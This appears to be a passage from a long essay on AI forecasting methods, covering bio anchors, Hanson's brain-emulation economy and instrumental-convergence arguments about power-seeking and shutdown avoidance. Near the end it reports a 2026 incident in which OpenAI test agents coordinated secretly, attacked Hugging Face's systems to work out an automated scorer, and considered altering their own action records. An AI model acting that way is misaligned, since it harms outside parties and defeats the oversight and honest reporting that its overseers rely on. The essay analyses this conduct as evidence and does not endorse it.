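Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this approach in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works" in the title. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the argument as a dialogue in *Bio Anchors*. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's side protests that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Alexander's Yudkowsky answers that people keep making such estimates and that they have never worked. He expects someone to publish another one two years before the end of the world, still putting AGI 30 years away.

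Moravec's failed forecast supports Yudkowsky's argument, although Cotra had corrected for the main cause of that failure by including the computation needed for training. A researcher could feed Cotra's model the figures for 2000, but this wouldn't be a proper hindcast and couldn't settle the argument, because there is no arrival date to compare with the model's output. If a method gives the same answer every year, that may only be because its inputs don't respond to the evidence.

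In a comment featured in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questioned Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. But at the rate of progress Cotra assumed, algorithms would have improved about 250-fold between 2000 and 2020, so machine learning cannot have been 300 times less efficient than the brain in both years. This seems to be a flaw that makes her estimate of the required computing power less reliable, though it doesn't show whether 300 was too high or too low for 2020.

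Yudkowsky also doubted that computation would be the deciding factor. He expected a new paradigm rather than ordinary algorithmic progress. He compared this to aviation, where steady improvement would not have let people in 1900 build the aeroplanes of 1920. He argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander later concluded that no such paradigm had appeared. He still thought Yudkowsky was right to expect a shorter timeline, because deep learning itself produced results sooner than Cotra had forecast.

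In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He had already conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that its many uncertain assumptions make it less reliable. The argument for treating it as a bound is that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so if developers could afford to do that by some date, they will probably have found a cheaper way before then. Even the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

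If the forecast is read as an upper bound, the arrival of transformative AI in 2030 would not count against the method. But the argument then supports only the loose claim that transformative AI is fairly likely this century. It doesn't support 2050 in particular, which many readers took to be the main result.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The first reason she listed was that a less capable model might be enough. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model might only need to automate most AI research, since AI progress would then speed up and the other capabilities would follow. A model for this narrower job could be smaller, and it might not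 need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

Cotra had assumed that the data a network needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters. In 2022, however, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in proportion, so a brain-sized network would need more data than she had allowed for.

The revision is hard to score as a correction because it came from rethinking the target as well as from new evidence. A forecast for automating AI research should give an earlier date than one for automating science, even if nothing else has changed.

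### Which input was wrong

By 2025 there were enough measurements to check Cotra's inputs directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander compares her yearly growth rates with later data from Epoch AI. He finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation. She had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%. Epoch AI likewise estimates that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

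Cotra said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not yet for a transformative model.

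Her adjustment was the smaller part of the mistake. Even with the study's unadjusted rate, she would have been far below 200%. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already made the quick improvements.

Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research. The two had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Astral Codex Ten puts the overall growth at 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in that threefold gap, and everything else for only about 1.3.

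Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 make the error look less one-sided. A simplified calculation starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and counts the years to the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34:

| Rates used | Computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, after 2025 | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold | 2049 |
| Algorithms corrected | 1.9-fold | 3.0-fold | 2035 |
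| Computation corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 2037 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 2031 |

The calculation ignores the fast growth that Cotra expected before 2025, so it overstates her error on computation. It also omits her ceiling on spending, which would delay the first date. Still, her error on algorithmic progress is the most damaging in both comparisons, and either correction alone would have moved her date by more than a decade.

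It is too early to say whether Cotra's spending forecast will hold. Her growth rate of 1.4-fold a year applies only from 2025, and John Crox, who updated Davidson's model that year, put recent growth at about 2.5-fold. Cotra's ceiling for a single training run was 1% of US GDP, which would now be about $300 billion. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, but that figure covers all kinds of AI computing across the industry.

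The table also helps explain why Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave so little warning. She worried most about the horizon length, but at the rates she assumed, a thousandfold error in it shifts the date by only about eight years, whereas an error in a growth rate compounds every year. She had given algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation single paths instead of ranges, so the final distribution left out uncertainty about them. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for this and correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, although he had two more years of data. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out how little research supported the algorithmic forecast, in a critique mainly about Moore's law.

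### How much the correction proves

Alexander finds the episode somewhat encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast close to today's. Crox's updated version of Davidson's model moves the date from 2040 to about 2030, but by his figures the measured growth rates only bring it forward to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate is much harder to check than the size of a training run.

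Using current forecasts to grade an old one is also a problem. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, but this shows only what forecasters believe, and they share much of the same data. If transformative AI arrives in 2052, Cotra's median will have been exactly right, though partly by luck. The measurements show that her growth rates were too low, but they can't show that her anchors were right. Sarma and colleagues call for independent researchers to test influential models of this kind and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

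Even the threefold figure for algorithms was measured on tasks that existing models can do, so using it here assumes that the same rate applies to a transformative model. Cotra needed to know how fast the computation required to train such a model was falling, and no one can measure that until someone has trained one. Her reasons for expecting slower progress there could still prove sound.

### Erdil's price for the missing algorithm

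Erdil instead estimates how much computation it would take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 FLOP of useful computation, a limit set by thermodynamics. The AI field has so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Erdil assumes that the amount needed lies between what the field has already used and 10^45 FLOP, with equal probability for each factor of ten in that range.

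He expects total computation to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold steps. There are 15 such steps from 10^30 to the upper limit, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for the model being wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation and can spread the cost of training over every copy of a model.

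Changing the limits has little effect on the answer. Starting from 10^26 lowers the 20% to 16%, and replacing 10^45 with Cotra's 10^41 raises it to 27%. The assumption that all the steps are equally likely matters much more. Human researchers may search far more efficiently than evolution did, in which case most of the probability belongs near the bottom of the range. A thousandfold rise in computation in five years means about fourfold a year, which is close to the recent rate for the largest training runs. That growth is easy to check, but nobody knows how to measure how far the search has got.

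## Robin Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Erdil tried to estimate what it would take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Whole brain emulation would avoid that search by copying a brain cell by cell. Researchers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, work out how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model is accurate enough, it should talk, remember and work as that person would.

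In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls a brain emulation an "em". He expects ems to arrive within roughly a century and to take over most jobs once they are cheap. From that premise he tries to deduce what a whole society would look like, including its wages, cities, laws, wars, marriages and religion.

### How Hanson chooses his assumptions

Hanson assumes that brain emulations ("ems") are cheap to make, and applies standard results from physics, computer science and the social sciences. Where these don't settle a detail, he picks the most likely value, or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. For example, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Near the end of the book, he briefly considers variations on this baseline scenario, such as faster progress in other kinds of AI or laws that restrict copying.

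Much of the book depends on two further assumptions. The first is that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so ems remain recognisably human apart from small tweaks. The second is that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. If they were more capable, employers might have little use for ems.

Some of the deductions are close to pure physics. A typical em in the baseline thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so this em would take a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a signal to reach another em 15 kilometres away and return. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the distance within which two such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality, and he concludes that ems will crowd into a few dense cities.

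### From copying to wages

The central economic deduction follows from supply and demand alone. Suppose the hardware to run one em rents for 20 cents an hour, and accountants earn $50 an hour. Anyone with permission to copy a good accountant can rent a computer, run a copy, and keep nearly all of the $50. Others will do the same, and the extra accountants will push the wage down until making another copy is no longer profitable.

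Human workers multiply much more slowly than ems. If demand for accountants rises today, their wages can stay high for years while new ones train, and raising an additional worker from birth takes about two decades. With ems, higher demand quickly leads to more copies, so the supply of labour becomes what economists call highly elastic.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage has three parts. The first is the cost of renting and running the hardware. The second is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If training an accountant em costs $1 million and 10,000 copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds 10 cents an hour to the wage. The third is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job.

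That competition matters because a single outstanding accountant could refuse to let her copies work for less than $40. Hanson estimates that this power to hold out for high pay mostly disappears once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and developers have found about 1,000 useful mental tweaks. Almost all wages would then be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the example, that is at most about 80 cents an hour, far too little for a human to live on.

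Hanson calls these wages Malthusian. In Malthus's model, population grows whenever wages exceed what people need to survive, until the additional workers bring wages back down. In a review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this model the centre of the book. He noted that it has failed to describe human beings for centuries, but accepted that it would work for minds that people can copy like software. Hanson points out that it also described most humans before the industrial era. Wages rose above subsistence when output began to grow faster than population, and copying would let the population catch up again. This step therefore has some historical evidence, which most deductions about future AI lack.

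Low wages need not make ems miserable, because they don't go hungry or fall ill and can spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) disputes Hanson's claim that wealth per em will fall greatly, because one could equally describe ems as rich people with high living expenses. This disagreement is about how to measure wealth and doesn't affect the prediction about labour costs.

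### From wages to growth

In today's economy, investors can double the number of machines much faster than anyone can double the number of workers. Suppose machines and buildings account for a third of output, and labour for the other two-thirds. In a standard economic model, doubling only the machines and buildings raises output by about 26%. If factories can also produce workers, by making the computers that brain emulations run on, investors can double machines, buildings and workers together, which doubles output. The larger economy can then double again, so its growth rate depends mainly on how quickly it can reproduce its own equipment.

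Hanson estimates that an em economy would double every few weeks. He bases this on the time factories now need to duplicate their mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. He doesn't think the speed of ems' thinking would add much to growth. Another review, Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, gives his baseline as a doubling at least every month. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two. Two years of monthly doublings would multiply output about 17 million times, and a typical em would experience those two years as 2,000.

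The historical trend adds little support for a doubling time of a few weeks. *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) presents ems as a possible cause of the next growth mode, but Hanson's fits to past modes leave its doubling time very uncertain. The few-weeks figure therefore depends mostly on the factory estimate, which assumes that energy and raw materials can grow just as quickly.

### Testing theories on near cases

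Years before the book appeared, Hanson had explained why he would trust ordinary economics in such an unfamiliar world. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about AI on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI would improve itself, suddenly and without warning, from near powerlessness to overwhelming power. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They spent much of the debate on what kind of reasoning could support either estimate.

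Hanson's rule was to test theories on near cases before applying them to far ones. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it, alongside rival methods, on many similar questions that resolve soon. Errors are hard to notice in a theory about something remote, even though such theories are easy to invent. To study the arrival of machine minds, he preferred the economics of growth and innovation because many researchers had tried it on real economies for decades. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions about AI risk.

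Hanson treated the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a close parallel to AI self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team went on to develop the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this had been a very favourable opportunity for a small group to race ahead of the world by improving its own tools, if that was ever possible. He concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

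Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing because Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged, while a self-improving AI would change the mind doing the engineering. More generally, he argued that a trend is only reliable while its causes stay the same. Moore's law held while human engineers, whose brains always ran at the same speed, designed the chips. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to outpace the old trend.

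Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to reason from causes in cases without precedent. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who knows how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles can make the same prediction without having seen a victim. Yudkowsky accepted that causal reasoning about something new is much less precise than the chemist's. He thought it could support a loose claim, such as that progress will speed up, but not a doubling time.

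Yudkowsky's best challenge to Hanson's rule of using only tested theories was to ask how anyone could have used theories tested before humans existed to foresee human intelligence. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Forecasters who follow his rule can therefore miss the kind of event that matters most. But Hanson also had a good reply, that needing a new theory doesn't make an untested one trustworthy. Many untested theories are available, and most will be wrong.

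It is also unclear how far a tested theory can be extended before it no longer counts as tested. Economists have tested supply and demand in many markets, but never in one where workers could be copied overnight. In a 1998 paper, Hanson modelled machine workers that became steadily cheaper. Yudkowsky objected that the model ignored machines that think faster, and that a hundred times as many researchers are not equivalent to researchers who work a hundred times as fast. He asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it became a new one. Hanson answered that simple economic models normally combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity, though he agreed that a model of research could reasonably treat speed separately. Neither of them found a clear point at which a standard model becomes a new one.

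The rule works better for ems than for self-improving AI because ems have human minds, though those minds might not stay human for long. Hanson expected developers to make ems several orders of magnitude cheaper to run by trying out shortcuts. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do this without driving the ems insane could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than they needed, so developers could save a lot by leaving some of it out. That is plausible, but the baseline then depends on developers learning to simplify a mind without learning to improve it.

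### Long chains of assumptions

A conclusion that depends on many likely steps can still be unlikely. The predicted fall in wages requires ems to become cheap before other AI can do their jobs, governments to allow copying, and enough scanned people to compete. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a 51% chance. With ten such steps, it would have an 11% chance. Many of the book's details, such as its prediction that ems may take up group singing, depend on long chains of steps like this.

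A detailed scenario can be consistent and still be improbable. But the claims in *The Age of Em* don't all depend on one another. If Hanson is wrong about singing, his argument about wages is unaffected, and a reader can accept the early steps without the later ones.

The assumption of competition is one of the less secure early steps in Hanson's argument. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, argued that the first group to build ems could copy a few loyal experts into a workforce of millions with the same aims. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company. Hanson replied that even twins fight, that secrets leak, and that the leading project would probably be no more than about a year ahead. A year is a long lead if output can double every month, although growth would presumably be slower at the start. Hanson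 also thought that only draconian worldwide enforcement could stop people from running cheap ems illegally. Both men were making political predictions, for which economic theory is much less useful than it is for predicting wages.

In a list of objections on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that Hanson often predicts ems will behave in some way because humans do, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thinks employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, which would make most of Hanson's details roughly the opposite of the truth.

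This criticism is partly unfair, because Hanson does allow for selection. His ems are as exceptional as Olympic champions and may work 12 hours a day. But he also expects them to be married and religious more often than most people, because he thinks these traits go with productivity. That link may not hold among copies that employers choose for a single job and often delete after a short task. By Hanson's own rule, this deduction deserves less trust than the one about wages, since it applies a pattern from ordinary human lives to workers who live very differently.

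### After language models

In 2008 Hanson guessed that emulation would come before directly programmed AI. He thought emulation was two to six decades away, while most older AI researchers he knew of thought direct programming was many decades from success. His later claim that AI would be less than halfway to human ability came from extending past progress, much as his 2012 survey of experts did.

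Since 2020, language models have learned to write, program and answer questions in most fields, without anyone scanning a brain to build them. This doesn't strictly refute the premise, because Hanson's range for emulation runs from about 2028 to 2068 and there is no agreed way to measure "halfway". But for the premise to hold, AI would now have to stall long enough for brain scanning and cell modelling to catch up, which looks unlikely. The order in which the technologies arrive is the book's only major assumption that can be checked so far, and the evidence is going against it.

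Hanson had included faster progress in AI software among his variations. His broader view of innovation has done better than his guess about emulation. After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he predicted that the abilities of future AI would come mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, and only a little from new designs. Large companies later built language models by training them on enormous amounts of text and computation, and no single team left all the others behind. That fits his account better than the one he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which a small project suddenly overtakes the world. But Yudkowsky's main claim was about what happens once an AI understands how to do AI research, so the success of language models alone doesn't refute it. Hanson made an exception for this case in 2013, writing that economic concepts should guide the discussion until people see substantial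 self-improvement by AI.

The deduction about wages is almost the same if the copyable workers are trained AI models instead of brain emulations. A company can run a trained model on as many computers as it can afford and spread the training cost over all the copies. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument without ems. If production needs something scarce that investment can't quickly supply, adding AI workers makes each additional worker less valuable. Human wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which is probably less than a person needs to live. This assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. As long as some essential tasks still need people, cheap AI could instead make those people's work more valuable.

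Hanson's deduction about growth requires more than language models, because for the economy to double every month, machines would also have to do the physical work, including building the factories that make more machines.

Hanson's conclusions that rely on human nature don't carry over to AI that didn't start as a copy of a person. He expects groups of copies to trust each other more than families do, and old ems to retire as their minds become inflexible. He also suggests that ems might treat ordinary humans much as people now treat retirees, whom they rarely rob or kill. An AI not copied from a person might feel none of the gratitude he expects from ems. One of his arguments against a sudden AI takeover also fails if such an AI arrives before ems, because he expected the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appeared. Without a human mind to start from, a forecaster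 needs another way to predict the AI's goals.

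## Deducing what goals an advanced AI would pursue

It may be possible to predict what an advanced AI will want along the way even if nobody can guess what it will ultimately want. Someone flying abroad to see a glacier and someone flying abroad to sell a boat both need a passport. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the similar claim that AI agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

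In an early version of this reasoning, *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it calculate more digits.

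This is a deductive model that predicts a kind of behaviour but not when it will occur. Many accounts of AI takeover, including one branch of the scenario AI 2027, use it to explain the AI's motive.

### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues fix the environment and ask which actions would be optimal under most of the reward functions the agent could have.

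They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average runs over possible reward functions.

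Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leads to one end state, or continue and choose among three others. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 chance that the agent must continue to reach the best one. The agent's power is the average, over these draws, of the highest reward it can still reach. This is 1/2 if it switches off, the average of one draw, and 3/4 if it continues, the average of the highest of three draws.

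The theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 9 for being off and 5, 2 and 1 for the other end states, can be arranged in 24 ways. Being off gets the 9 in six arrangements, and one of the other end states gets it in 18. So switching off is optimal under the original rewards, but continuing is optimal under most arrangements of them. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

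The result on shutdown has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so one-off gains and losses don't count.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that someone could make the smaller set fit inside the larger by swapping states in pairs. The agent's other worthwhile outcomes must not involve the same states.

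Many environments meet the last condition, because shutdown is usually one state with no way out. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. If we keep the rules and vary the scoring, most scoring systems favour staying alive.

The theorem does not show that an advanced AI would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

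### Costs, labels and random goals

The example assumes that continuing doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If resisting a shutdown reduces it by c, continuing is worthwhile only if the best of the three end states beats being off by more than c, which has a probability of 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. If c is 0.5, half the full range of rewards, the probability falls from 75% to about 27%. The theorem avoids this problem because its agent averages reward over an endless future, so a one-off loss doesn't change the average. That doesn't hold for an AI with a task to finish by Friday.

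In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow makes the same point about people. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Some reply that a superintelligent AI could acquire wealth and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so saying there would be few already assumes something about the AI's desires. This answers only part of the objection, because a more capable agent would also be more likely to succeed, whatever it wanted.

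Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to luck, actions that preserve her current desires, and actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay her. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

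The count also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the count is reliable, most agents should want to go there, and designers would have an easy way to make them safe. In the small example, splitting the off state into ten versions makes switching off the best choice in 10 cases out of 13.

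One could object that a sensible agent would see the ten versions as practically the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but it undermines the original count too. If an agent equally values the three end states that require staying on, they count as a single draw against the one for shutting down, and the 75% becomes 50%. A running machine can bring about more outcomes than one that is off, but this gives it a reason to stay on only if it cares about the differences between them.

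Thorstad also objects to treating goals as if they were drawn at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The fact that these numbers can be swapped doesn't mean he could easily have turned out a robber. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is a claim about how people design and train AI systems, and the theorem does not model training.

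### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad separates three claims that people making the informal argument tend to conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, fewer would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. People have several goals, and some of those goals limit how far they pursue the others.

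Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar argument about countries. A state may seek power without destroying its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. States have sometimes tried to destroy each other, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring. Still, a forecast of human extinction needs a premise about how strongly an AI would want power compared with its other goals, and instrumental convergence doesn't provide one.

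### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues also warned that agents rarely observe the full state of the world in real tasks, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to hold anyway. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. Their result requires only that someone can redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its reward function. This covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, so it is a good reply to critics who say that no real system is optimal.

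The deductive argument doesn't settle whether a trained system pursues the reward its developers used in training. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits its prediction to learned policies "insofar as" they optimise that reward, which they often may not do. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A theorem about agents that optimise for opening chests would have been little help in predicting this behaviour.

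Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller as systems learn from broader data. To illustrate, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan described to it, but it was answering a question, not carrying out a task.

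### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Hundreds of the agents then attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to study the incident, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had written the biological anchors report six years earlier.

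METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports how agents behaved on a set of exercises. The exercise writers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the required way, and agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack.

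The agents had already worked out the data they were supposed to retrieve. They concluded from a paper about the exercises that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the data the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

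The behaviour resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources. To pass a test, the agents took over computing resources and gained access to other people's systems. At least 20% of the agents studied also considered hiding evidence by altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

The prediction about self-preservation was less accurate. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. An agent that wants only to pass its own test shouldn't do this. But some of the agents that volunteered already expected to fail, and others had little computing budget left, so they may have had almost nothing to lose. The incident provides little evidence about whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown, because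 most of the leading ones stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently without warning.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. That rate can't be applied to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started, because those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

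The incident weakens the argument from GPT-4o's answer. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it anyway. A model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is poor evidence that it won't take that action.

### Other explanations

The agents may have been role-playing. A language model learns from text that includes many stories about hackers and rebellious machines, and a hacking exercise may prompt it to continue such a story. The agents' excitement on finding each other ("OH MY GOD!") would fit this explanation. METR inferred their motives largely from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which could also be part of the role. But they spent days on tedious technical problems connected with the scorer, which playing a role would not have required.

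Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation, because the instructions stated that agents could use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it. The authority of other agents was less clear. One researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the message board as orders.

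Training that rewards completing tasks seems a better explanation. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. If training rewarded earlier versions for passing tests by any route that worked, the model could have learned to look for such routes out of habit, without reasoning each time that access would be useful. Redwood Research (2026) notes that OpenAI has also said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

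Habit and instrumental reasoning can produce the same behaviour, but an agent that is reasoning should stop pursuing a means once it is no longer useful. There is a little evidence on this. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the practice programs, which would have let the agents swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection between the two. That looks like instrumental reasoning, although the agent's record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

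According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI said that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A hundredfold fall from 30% would leave about three cases in every thousand runs, while a fall from 1% would leave one in ten thousand. The figure doesn't contradict Omohundro, who made an exception for drives that designers counteract, but it suggests that the tendency depends on more than how capable the model is.

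### One goal is not convergence

The July attack is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes seize resources they were never offered to reach an unrelated goal. Omohundro described that behaviour about 18 years earlier, when no system could have shown it. His reason for expecting it, instrumental convergence, is harder to confirm because it is a claim about agents with many different goals, and nearly all the agents in the attack were pursuing the same one, a passing score. They were also copies of just two models from one company. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought lasting control over people, so the incident barely supports Thorstad's third claim.

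In a controlled test, researchers would give one model several unrelated goals and vary whether extra access helped with each. The deduction would be supported if the model sought access only when it was useful, whatever the goal, but a habit from training would be more likely if it sought access regardless. In some runs, researchers would also warn the model of a shutdown, timed so that it would sometimes prevent the model from finishing and sometimes make no difference. They would also need to repeat the test on models with different training. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, and Cotra wrote afterwards that they had "only scratched the surface" of what the agents did and why.

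## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to try to improve themselves, because a better system is more likely to reach its goals. AI can also improve AI without having that aim. Developers use it to write code and run experiments, and if this helps them build a better model, they can use that model to build the next one faster. If this research feedback loop is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating by itself.

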